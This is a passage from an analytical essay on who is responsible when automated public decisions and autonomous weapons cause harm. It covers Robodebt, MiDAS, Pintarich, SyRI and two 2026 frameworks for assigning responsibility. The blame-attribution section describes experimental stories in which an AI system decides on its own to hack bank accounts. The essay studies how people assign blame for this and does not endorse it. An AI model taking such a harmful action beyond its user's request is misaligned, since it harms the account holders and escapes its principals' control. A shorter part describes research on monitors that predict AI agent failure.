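This seems mostly right for the benefit system. Before the system started, the agency could have written a right to test the model into the contract, named someone to investigate errors and paid caseworkers to redo a random sample of decisions every month. If it did none of this and later says that nobody could have known about the double-counted jobs, its own choices explain much of why nobody knew.

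Still, not every gap is worth closing. A monthly sample of 200 cases would probably miss a defect that affects one claimant in 10,000, and a sample large enough to find it reliably might cost almost as much as going back to caseworkers. The agency can justify accepting this risk if it compensates the people the defect harms. Compensation doesn't make anyone blameworthy for the defect, but it lets claimants get their money back without having to prove blame.

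An institution can also close a gap only on paper, by making someone responsible who has no power to prevent the harm.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the operator can similarly protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

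One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice. They made serious mistakes, which were the focus of much of the public discussion. Elish drew attention to the automation that had left them little to do until it disconnected.

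Full automation removes the operator, but I would still look for a crumple zone elsewhere in the organisation.

 

A technician who starts the nightly run may face questions about a wrongful suspension, though they never saw the threshold. Helpline staff take the angry calls. The agency may even send the claimant a letter blaming her for not correcting her wage record, when nobody had told her it was wrong.

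An assessor can tell a crumple zone from a responsible official, even if both hold the same title, by asking what would have happened if the person had objected. An official who could have refused authorisation, and had enough time and information to do so, is not a crumple zone, but a deputy who had to sign because the ministry had already paid for the system probably is.

### The responsibility tensor

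Two proposals from 2026 try to turn such judgements into a procedure. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, are concerned with AI agents that act over many steps, often using add-on "skills" that other people wrote. Every skill can pass its own safety review while the combination still breaks a rule. Hu and colleagues argue that nobody can assign responsibility for such harm without provenance, meaning records of what each component did and what each party knew. Their method can be put as four steps:

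1. List the parties and the components that each one developed, deployed or maintained.
2. Estimate each party's causal contribution. This is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's decisions had been removed or neutralised.
3. Decide whether each party could have foreseen the harm, judged by what a reasonably informed actor in its role should have anticipated. A party that could not have foreseen it gets no share.
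4. Divide responsibility among the remaining parties in proportion to their causal contributions. Any remainder goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through certification or compensation, but failed to.

This gives each party *p* a share *ρ* of the responsibility for a harm *ω*. The tensor, a table with three dimensions instead of two, breaks the share down further. Its entry *R*[*p*, *ω*, *d*] is the party's responsibility along a dimension *d*, such as law, professional standards or ethics. To get back to a single share, an assessor gives each dimension a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculates

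*ρ*(*p*, *ω*) = Σ *w*(*d*) × *R*[*p*, *ω*, *d*]

The claimant lost her payments because of the contractor's defect, the agency's threshold and the official's authorisation. Changing any one of these would have prevented the suspension, so each party's causal contribution is 1. If the official could not have foreseen the harm because the contractor misled them, the official gets no share of the responsibility, and the contractor and agency get equal shares.

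However, the rules don't say how large those shares are. The contractor and the agency could have 0.5 each, or 0.3 each with 0.4 left for institutions, because Hu and colleagues define the institutional share as whatever remains. An assessor who wanted to be lenient with both parties could assign most of the responsibility to institutions. In the benefit case, the agency might also be one of the institutions that should have closed the gap, and so be counted twice.

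The dimension weights cause another problem. Suppose the assessor gives the contractor 0.8 for standards and 0.2 for law, and gives the agency 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, each party's share is 0.5. If standards count for three quarters of the total, the contractor's share rises to 0.65 and the agency's falls to 0.35. Yet their causal contributions are still equal, so under step 4 their shares should be too. The two calculations give the same shares only if the assessor chooses entries and weights that make them match.

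Hu and colleagues leave the weights to the people who govern each field, and say that how to set and update them is an open question. They see disagreement about the weights as useful because it exposes conflicts of values. That seems reasonable as long as claimants or their representatives have a say. If only the agency and the contractor choose the weights, they will have little reason to give weight to the dimensions on which they do badly.

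The paper's experiments test whether a monitor can predict from the first part of an AI agent's activity that the agent will fail. They do not validate the shares. On four benchmarks, including web browsing and terminal work, the trained monitors did substantially better than chance. In one web-browsing example, the monitor estimated the risk of failure at 0.51 after a badly aimed search query, typically about a quarter of the way through the task. The researchers then used their own judgement to attribute the query to a skill developer who had not specified the limits of the search.

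Without full records, the tensor identifies the parties but not how much each contributed. Hu and colleagues try to stop anyone from benefiting from poor records by asking what each party should have foreseen, so a contractor could not escape responsibility by never testing its model. But the contractor might still benefit from deleting its training records, because if nobody can estimate its causal contribution, more of the responsibility may end up in the institutional remainder.

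### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang designed their method for courts that examine a harm after it has happened. Under what they call operational agency, a court treats three features of an AI system as evidence about the people who shaped it, without making the system a legal person. Each feature stands in for an element of legal fault.

| Feature of the system | What it stands in for | Possible evidence in the benefit case |
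| --- | --- | --- |
| The goal it pursues | Intent | An instruction to the contractor to maximise savings |
| What it can predict | Foreseeability | Test reports, or logs that mark some scores as unreliable |
| Its safeguards | The standard of care | Whether claimants received a warning before their payments stopped |

The court then draws a graph whose nodes are people, organisations and AI systems, and whose links show how they influenced each other. Every link has a direction, a label and a weight, which Mukherjee and Chang grade as heavy, moderate or light. In the benefit case, the contractor would have a link to the model for designing it, the agency for setting the threshold, and the official for authorising it. The model cannot be liable, so the court uses it only to connect those choices to the harm.

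A judge or jury sets the weights after hearing the evidence on the three features. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a single internal email about a possible risk might support a moderate weight, while a pattern of warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons would justify a heavy one. A court could use a scale from 1 to 5 instead of these labels. Unlike Shapley shares, the weights do not add to a fixed total, so three links can all be heavy. The court still needs the ordinary rules of comparative fault to decide who pays how much.

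Mukherjee and Chang assess safeguards with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A party breaches its duty of care by omitting a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose 400 of the 800 monthly mistakes are wrongful suspensions that cost the claimants $500 each, or $200,000 in total. If warning letters would prevent half of them and cost $20,000 a month, an agency that didn't send them saved $20,000 but exposed claimants to $100,000 in avoidable losses. That would be good evidence for weighting the agency's link heavily.

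Mukherjee and Chang's five real cases include a robotaxi accident in October 2023, which is the closest of the five to full automation. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car's software mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. They focus on the link from Cruise to its software, and point out that a safer design was available because a competitor, Waymo, had published a protocol under which its cars brake to a full stop after a collision.

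Their evidence that Cruise should have foreseen the accident is weaker. It includes the company's recall of 950 vehicles and its own investigation, both of which came afterwards. These show that the software had a defect, but not that Cruise could have known about it on the day. A benefits agency could face the same unfairness if a court treated a later correction of its model as proof that the agency should have found the error earlier.

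The five cases illustrate the method but do not test whether the weights are reliable. A fairly simple test would be to give several judges the same evidence, ask each to weight the links separately, and compare the results. If one judge called the agency's link light and another called it heavy, the graph would still help organise the evidence, but an assessor could not rely much on the weights.

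Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that their method depends on the records a court can obtain and interpret. They expect lawyers to get design documents and logs through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. A claimant who appeals to the agency itself may have no power to demand these records. If the contractor kept no logs, the court would have less basis for giving the contractor's link a heavy weight, unless it held the missing logs against the contractor. Legal duties to keep logs would make such gaps less likely.

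The method might discourage some record-keeping. Under it, a developer must act on any risk warning the system logs, and Mukherjee and Chang expect more of developers whose systems predict more. A contractor could respond by building a model that never reports its own uncertainty. Mukherjee and Chang partly guard against this by also asking what a reasonable developer would have discovered, but that is harder to prove than that a warning was logged.

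When nobody could have foreseen the harm, Mukherjee and Chang would find no fault, because they want to protect developers who took reasonable care. Under Hu and colleagues' method, an institution is responsible even then if it had the authority and capacity to close or absorb the gap. The second answer is more useful to a claimant who can't pay her rent, since it gives her someone to ask for compensation. But calling that institution blameworthy would be misleading if it had no more warning than the contractor.

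### Whom people blame

Neither proposal relies on public opinion, but judges, jurors and voters bring their own intuitions to these cases. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five experiments from March 2026 on such intuitions. British and American participants, recruited online, read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. They rated how much each party caused the losses and deserved blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

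In the first experiment, the AI chose the hacking, and participants rated it above the user for both causality (effect size 0.78) and blame (0.66). These effect sizes are the average difference between the two ratings divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. Conventionally, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The table shows the average ratings from the second experiment, which varied how much the AI decided, and the fourth, which added a developer.

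| Story | Participants | User: cause / blame | AI: cause / blame | Developer: cause / blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User orders the hacking | 54 | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | Not in the story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 56 | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | Not in the story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 52 | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | Not in the story |
| User orders the hacking, developer had ignored test results | 81 | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
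| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking, developer had not tested properly | 78 | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user far more than the AI (effect size 0.96). When the AI chose the method, they blamed the AI more (effect size 0.48). Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The benefit system may be closer to the first case than the second, because the agency chose both the threshold and what would happen above it. If so, the public might blame the agency more than the model. But this is only a guess, because the agency, unlike the user who ordered the hacking, did not intend to harm anyone.

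In the fourth row, participants rated the developer well above the AI for both causality (effect size 0.84) and blame (0.98), even though the developer was far removed from the hacking. In the fifth, the user's causality rating was 13 points lower than in the same story without a developer, although the new version said that the user had left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping and that the developer expected users to watch it. So participants did not turn the user into a crumple zone, at least when they also knew that the developer had neglected its tests.

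The third experiment, with 160 participants, swapped the roles. A person who decided to hack accounts after a vague request from an AI received 93 for causality and 94 for blame, compared with 80 and 74 for the AI that had made the same decision (effect sizes 0.73 and 0.94). If people judge benefit decisions similarly, they may blame a model less than a caseworker for the same wrongful suspension.

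The researchers say their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when the AI acted autonomously. This confuses whether people blame someone with whether anyone meets the conditions for deserving blame. Matthias asked the second question, and he could accept that people will blame someone anyway. The participants also put a good deal of blame on the AI, which doesn't show that an AI can deserve it. The researchers themselves call their work descriptive, not normative. It is also limited to written stories about one kind of crime, in which the participants knew exactly what everyone had done.

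The fifth experiment gives a good reason not to let such ratings settle a case. It reused the story in which the AI chooses the hacking, but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The 80 people who read this version gave the user average ratings of 25 for causality and 28 for blame, down from 51 and 50 in the earlier version, although the user had made the same request. An agency could perhaps reduce the blame it receives in a similar way, by describing its system to a court as a data-matching module, a scoring module and a payment module.

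## Automated public decisions that went wrong

Unlike the participants in those experiments, a court or an inquiry has to find out who did what, often years after the failure. The agency may no longer employ anyone who judged individual cases.

### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how large Dutch agencies came to automate routine decisions. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials who deal with the public judge each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they work through software that leaves them little choice. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from beginning to end, and the remaining staff design it, manage it, or deal with questions and objections.

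The agency for student grants went through all three stages. Its officials once had enough freedom to give a woman a smaller grant because she could sew her own clothes. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. The human share, as Douer and Meyer define it, was probably already close to zero when officials pressed the button, so the 1986 law may have changed their formal position more than it changed the decisions.

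Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the people who design the systems. Designers must choose definitions and turn vague legal terms into exact rules. An administrative court rejected the way designers of the student grant system had translated the rules on travel expenses. A designer's mistake applies to every student at once, not just to the cases one prejudiced official would handle. Bovens and Zouridis asked who checks these designers and to whom they are accountable. They saw this mainly as a question of political control, because writing the software comes close to writing the rules.

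*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reported that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. The tax decision also sets a person's official income, which other agencies use for means-tested benefits. A mistake at the tax office can therefore reduce someone's benefit at an agency where nobody did anything wrong.

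Inquiries are held only when something has gone wrong, so the failures below can't show how often full automation fails. They do show what courts and inquiries asked when it did.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had earned too much while receiving income support. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

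Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half, she earned nothing and received a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Her income over the whole year averaged A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the average makes it look as if she should have received only A$100 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe A$6,500, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

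In July 2016 the government introduced an online system that automated much of the investigation, according to a Commonwealth Ombudsman paper. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the system calculated debts and notified people of them, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Under the case-level definition, these decisions were fully automated.

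Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reported that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019. The government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. That is about A$2,000 each. These figures don't give an error rate in the same sense as the 8% in the benefit case, because a debt that relied on averaging alone had no legal basis even if the person had been overpaid by a similar amount.

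The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement, most of it refunds and cancelled debts, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined decisions ranging from the original budget proposal to the handling of complaints. It concluded that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews under the online system before 2017 and 928,751 under its two successors. About 81% of the reviews therefore came after the problems should, in the Commission's view, have been clear to the government, and the decision to continue the scheme mattered at least as much to the people in those reviews as the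 decision to start it.

The *Government Response* says ministers of the former government bear ultimate responsibility. It came from a government of the opposing party, which had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Royal Commission also criticised ministers and senior officials. The consequences for individuals were limited:

- The Australian Public Service Commission found that two former department heads had breached the code of conduct 25 times in total. As PS News reported, they escaped sanctions because they had already left the public service.
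- The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017.
- It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included the former prime minister Scott Morrison, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*.

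The anti-corruption body did not refer either official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that such bodies can force witnesses to answer, but prosecutors can't then use the answers against them. The public got a fuller account partly because of this limit on prosecution. The officials still faced consequences in Bovens's sense, which includes bad publicity, but someone who lost A$2,000 might reasonably have expected more.

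Nobody in these proceedings quantified the algorithm's influence. The closest anyone came was the Royal Commission's statement, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm". This doesn't separate the effect of automation from that of income averaging, which would have produced the same unlawful debts if an official had done it by hand.

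The official could not have produced so many of them. The online system carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017, or about 8,500 a week. If each had taken an official one hour, the agency would have needed more than 220 people working full time. Automation probably did much of its damage by letting the agency apply a bad rule with little staff time, and a weight for the algorithm's role in each decision would not capture this. An official reviewing the file might also have asked for payslips and noticed the mistake, but nobody has measured how often.

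### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The system compared claimants' records with information from employers, and could spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's earnings. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud by default. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 might owe $5,000. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

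The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Wrong about fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 of the 62,784 fraud findings were wrong. Some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake, since the review concerned fraud.

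This is unusually good evidence for an assessor, because the same agency used the same software with and without people. If the two groups of cases were similar, human involvement reduced the error rate by 41 percentage points and would have prevented about 16,500 of the wrong findings that MiDAS made alone. But the groups may have differed, since staff might have handled cases in which the claimant had replied, and replies would make innocence easier to see. Staff had also seen MiDAS's output, so their 44% error rate doesn't show how they would have done without it. That rate is still terrible, and an agency could not defend it by pointing out that a human took part.

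FAST Enterprises and SAS supplied software, CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project, and the agency decided to let the system make findings without review. In 2018 a federal judge allowed claimants to pursue constitutional claims against the companies, ruling that the claimants had plausibly alleged that the companies acted on the state's behalf. In 2019 an appeals court refused, at that stage, to grant agency officials immunity from the claim that they had denied people a fair process.

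In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the case against the state itself, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that people could seek damages for a violation of their right to due process under the state constitution. Michigan then settled for $20 million. The allegation that the agency had taken people's money without proper notice or a chance to respond was enough, so the court did not need to determine how much of the 85% came from the software and how much from the agency's rules. This simplified the claimants' case, but the settlement left the division of responsibility between the state and its contractors unresolved.

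### A letter without a decision

Both of those cases assumed that the agency had made a decision, but in *Pintarich* an Australian court concluded that it had not. A taxpayer who owed A$1.17 million had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. According to Harwood Andrews' *Automated processes*, an official entered information into a computer template, and the resulting letter offered to accept a lump sum by 30 January 2015. The taxpayer took this to settle the interest too, but the tax office later said he still owed it.

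In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that they held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. They accepted that a natural reading of the tax office's letter supported the taxpayer, but found that no decision had been made because the official had never considered whether to cancel the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of a decision must change with technology because agencies increasingly decide things without human thought.

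If a court applied the majority's test to the benefit system, suspending a claimant's payments would not be a decision, because nobody thinks about her individual case. She might then have nothing to appeal against. Strangely, an agency's action would be harder to challenge when the agency had given the case less thought. *Pintarich* doesn't settle this, because it concerned a letter that an official had set in motion. Several Australian statutes treat a computer's output as the decision of a minister or department head, but an agency whose statute has no such provision could try to argue that it made no decision.

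German law avoids the problem by recognising fully automated administrative acts. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows them if a legal provision permits the automation and the case leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A tax procedure reform that took effect in January 2017 introduced the section. Guckelberger (2024) notes in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that related provisions on tax and social security allow full automation as long as nothing calls for an official to handle the individual case.

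Under this approach, nobody has to look for a mental process. The act belongs to the authority, and someone must have permitted the automation in law, so a forum has at least one earlier choice to examine. The ban on discretion is harder to apply. A rule that stops a benefit when income exceeds a fixed amount leaves nothing to assess. A score that estimates whether someone has probably stopped qualifying is different, because the agency set the threshold of 70 itself. I expect a German court would doubt that such a system satisfies section 35a, though the social security provision might be easier to satisfy.

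### Australia's unfinished reform

The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and published business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In November 2023 the government promised to develop the framework.

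By December 2026 there was still no such law. The government held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, and in July 2026 it put the Attorney-General in charge of the work. In early November, the Attorney-General's Department had not said when it would publish a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report on the debate.

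Some narrower rules exist. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials who request legislation that a system needs express legal authority to make administrative decisions. From 10 December 2026, organisations will also have to describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies, as HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) explains. A privacy policy covers everyone, so it may not help a claimant find out what happened in her case.

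Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a more ambitious bill in September 2026. According to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require risk assessments and explanations to the people affected, and would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in early November.

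Meanwhile, the government has moved in the other direction in disability care. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a 2026 bill that would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and forming a state of mind. The bill would supply by statute the mental process that the court in *Pintarich* could not find, and would do so for the kind of judgement that section 35a reserves for people.

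The same article describes an aged-care tool that agencies have had to use since November 2025. Human assessors visit older people and collect the information, but the tool determines the level of support, which the assessors can't override. Some people whose health had got worse received a lower classification after reassessment. The department had received 834 requests for internal review. The assessors are in a worse position than the Dutch officials of the early 1980s, who could at least reject the computer's proposal. They also have to face the client, so they could easily become a moral crumple zone. The Senate had passed a bill to make the tool support professional judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed it at the time of the article.

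### Systems that sort people for officials

An algorithm can also do harm without making the final decision. From 2015, Dutch authorities used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to combine data on people in poor neighbourhoods and flag those with a higher risk of benefit fraud. Officials then decided whom to investigate and what action to take, so fraud penalties were not fully automated. The flags still mattered because people outside the chosen neighbourhoods did not face the same scrutiny.

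In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI. The government had not disclosed the risk model, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked, and the court found that the law did not protect private life well enough. It considered the effect of a risk report significant but did not decide whether the report counted as an automated decision under the GDPR. The government lost without anyone establishing how often officials followed the system. That seems right, because a secret system that selects poor people for investigation needs a justification even if officials ignore half of its suggestions.

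Canada's visa triage system has been much more open. It sorts applications for temporary visas by risk to help set processing priorities, and the immigration department has published both its impact assessment under the Canadian Directive and a peer review. Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. They found three gaps between the official account and what applicants experienced:

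- The documents described the system as transparent, but applicants still didn't understand how officials reached decisions, and pieced together theories from each other's results.
- The department presented a uniform procedure, while applicants' experience depended on their nationality and position in the world.
- The impact assessment did not adequately capture the harm of waiting.

People who post about visas on Reddit are probably more worried or disappointed than the average applicant. They also can't see what the triage system did, so they may blame it for delays or refusals that had other causes. The study is therefore better evidence about the published documents than about the algorithm.

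The finding about waiting still shows a weakness in measuring an algorithm's influence by its effect on the final decision. Suppose an officer would approve two applicants whatever the triage system does, but the system puts one at the front of the queue and the other four months back. The system has no influence on either decision, yet if the delay makes the second applicant miss her sister's wedding, it has harmed her as much as a refusal would have.

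In November 2025 Canada also published a register of AI systems across the federal government. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries describe each system's purpose, capabilities and data sources, and identify its developer and any vendor. But they contain little information on how much discretion staff have, what training they receive, or how they deal with uncertain results. The paper concludes that people can see the systems but have little basis for contesting them.

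The study covers what the register contains, not how the systems work, and different researchers might have classified some of the descriptions differently. But the register lacks the information an assessor would need to weigh an algorithm's influence. The entry for a system whose output staff always accept could look much the same as the entry for one they mostly ignore. The fields the study lists also don't identify who chose a threshold or authorised the system.

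### Accountability without a number

The courts got by without measuring influence because each case turned on a different question.

| Case | Question that decided it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Did the law allow debts that relied on averaged income? | No, so the government repaid or cancelled them |
| MiDAS | Could people seek damages for being denied a fair process? | Yes, and the state settled |
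| *Pintarich* | Had anyone reached a conclusion? | No, so the taxpayer lost |
| SyRI | Did the law protect private life well enough? | No, so the court overturned it |

The government lost three of the four cases. The taxpayer lost the other, which was the only one that depended on what a human had done in the individual case. These are a few well-known cases, so the pattern may not hold generally, but it suggests that a court can hold an institution to account by asking whether it had the legal power to run the system and whether it treated people fairly. Both questions apply equally well when an algorithm makes the whole decision.

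Investigators discovered the most serious misconduct in Robodebt: officials had misled their colleagues and the Ombudsman. They found this by reading thousands of documents and questioning more than 40 witnesses, and a numerical measure of the algorithm's influence would not have exposed it. Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would make such investigations easier. Proposals for new policies would have to include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law, and agencies would have to record the assumptions behind their expected savings. The Commission also wanted the Public Service Commissioner to be able to investigate former department heads and make disciplinary findings against former staff, so that officials could not avoid accountability by leaving.

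Michigan's taxpayers paid the $20 million, and without an estimate of each party's contribution, it's hard to say whether the contractors should have paid some of it. In Australia, nobody knows how much harm the government would have avoided if it had kept the averaging but had an official check every debt, or kept the automation but used people's actual fortnightly income. An agency that wants to avoid repeating these mistakes would like to know whether the averaging or the lack of checks was worse. It could find out by having officials decide a sample of the old cases again from payslips.

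## Autonomous weapons and the military chain of command

Military rules put more weight on what people do before a launch because nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong vehicle. An agency that wrongly stops a benefit, by contrast, can reopen the file and repay the claimant.

Suppose an army buys small drones that search an area for military trucks and fly into them without anyone approving the target. In tests, the software mistook 2% of civilian trucks for military ones. On one mission, a drone destroys a truck full of flour and kills the driver. No soldier chose that truck, but many people made decisions that led to the drone being there.

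### Choices before the launch

| Choice | Who usually makes it | How it could have contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement | Military planners | They wanted a weapon that works when the enemy jams its radio link, so no operator could stop it |
| Design | The manufacturer | Its engineers trained the software on too few pictures of civilian trucks |
| Testing | A test organisation | It tested the drones only in open desert |
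| Legal review | Military lawyers | They accepted the weapon without limiting where units could use it |
| Approval for use | Senior officials | They accepted the 2% error rate |
| Rules of engagement | The government and senior commanders | They allowed autonomous attacks far behind the front line |
| Place, time and type of target | The commander of the operation | The commander sent the drones to a road near a town for two hours |
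| Activation | The operator | The operator launched them without checking whether traffic had changed |

Several of these choices are made when an army buys the weapon, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's notice for a March 2026 event, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). During procurement, officials specify how people and the weapon will interact, lawyers review it, and testers check that it works. A commander who receives the drones two years later can't change any of that.

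The commander can still greatly change the expected number of mistakes by choosing where to send the drones. If ten civilian trucks use a desert road during the two hours, the drones will misclassify 0.2 of them on average. If 200 trucks use the road near the town, the average is 4. Assuming the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18% in the desert and 98% near the town. The drones are equally autonomous in both places, so an assessor who graded only their autonomy would miss the twentyfold difference in expected mistakes that the commander's order caused.

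The 2% figure might also be wrong near the town. If local delivery trucks look more like military ones than the trucks in the desert tests did, the true rate could be 10%, and the commander may not have known. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) addresses this by requiring commanders to use such weapons in a way that is consistent with their design, testing and approval. To apply that rule to the flour truck, an assessor would need to compare the test report with the commander's order.

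The operator comes last in the table and probably has the least room to act differently. An operator who had thirty seconds to decide whether to launch and had never seen the test results could well be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### Criminal, command and state responsibility

International law has several ways to hold someone responsible for an unlawful strike, and each has trouble with the flour truck.

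| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | Where it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual criminal liability | A person committed a crime or contributed to one, usually with intent and knowledge | The commander expected the drones to attack only military trucks |
| Command responsibility | A superior knew or should have known about subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them | A drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime |
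| State responsibility | The state's conduct broke an international obligation | A reasonable mistake may not break the law, and no court may have the power to hear the case |

Under the criminal doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their units. People often misunderstand the doctrine because soldiers also use the phrase for the general idea that a commander answers for everything the unit does. The doctrine would apply if an operator had deliberately launched the drones at a crowded market and the commander had let it happen. It does not apply if nobody in the unit committed a crime, though the army could still dismiss the commander for poor judgement.

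The commander might be directly liable, though. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person has knowledge of a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who had read the test report and knew how busy the road was could hardly claim to be surprised that the drones hit a civilian truck near the town. That defence would be much more plausible in the desert, where the chance was 18%. A prosecutor would still have to prove the rest of the crime, including that the commander knew the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. But a commander can have the required knowledge even if nobody picked the flour truck.

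The manufacturer's engineers are harder to hold criminally responsible. They would usually have to know that they were helping with a crime, and they may have trained the software years before the war, for a customer who promised to use it in the desert.

State responsibility suits full automation best, because no one has to identify a guilty individual. The armed forces launched the drones, and a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. But it is hard to find a forum for the claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so the driver's family cannot sue there. A state may also pay without admitting that it broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed when one of its warships shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but it never accepted legal liability,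 and the families never got an authoritative finding about who had done wrong.

### War algorithms

Much of this debate concerns weapons that fire by themselves. Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh (2016), in *War-Algorithm Accountability*, proposed looking at algorithms instead. They define a war algorithm as one that is written in computer code, works through a constructed system, and can operate in relation to armed conflict. The definition covers programs that only help to make a decision, so it would include software that suggests targets to an officer as well as software in drones.

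War-algorithm accountability is the duty to account for power over the design, development or use of such an algorithm. Lewis and his colleagues describe routes through state responsibility and individual responsibility for international crimes, as well as a looser group of measures they call scrutiny governance. These include legal reviews of weapons, monitoring and technical standards. A forum can use these measures before anyone has died and without having to prove a crime.

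This wider view fits the argument that automation in the use of force is a matter of degree. Soldiers have to find a possible target, identify it, decide whether it is worth attacking, choose a weapon, attack, and check the result. Software can do a little or a lot of the work at each step. Suppose one officer approves 100 targets from a computer's list in about 33 minutes, spending 20 seconds on each. Another spends a whole day studying traffic on a road before sending out the drones. The second officer may well have thought harder about civilians, even though only the first is in the loop.

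Armies used weapons without approving each strike long before they had artificial intelligence. A landmine, for example, explodes under whoever steps on it. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, although they strike without anyone choosing the victim.

The argument from degrees is useful because it makes an assessor look for algorithms earlier in the process. But an army could abuse it, since it can nearly always find some step at which a person did something and use that to avoid admitting that nobody looked at the flour truck. So an assessor should still record, for each strike, whether anyone judged that target before the attack.

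### The Dutch framework

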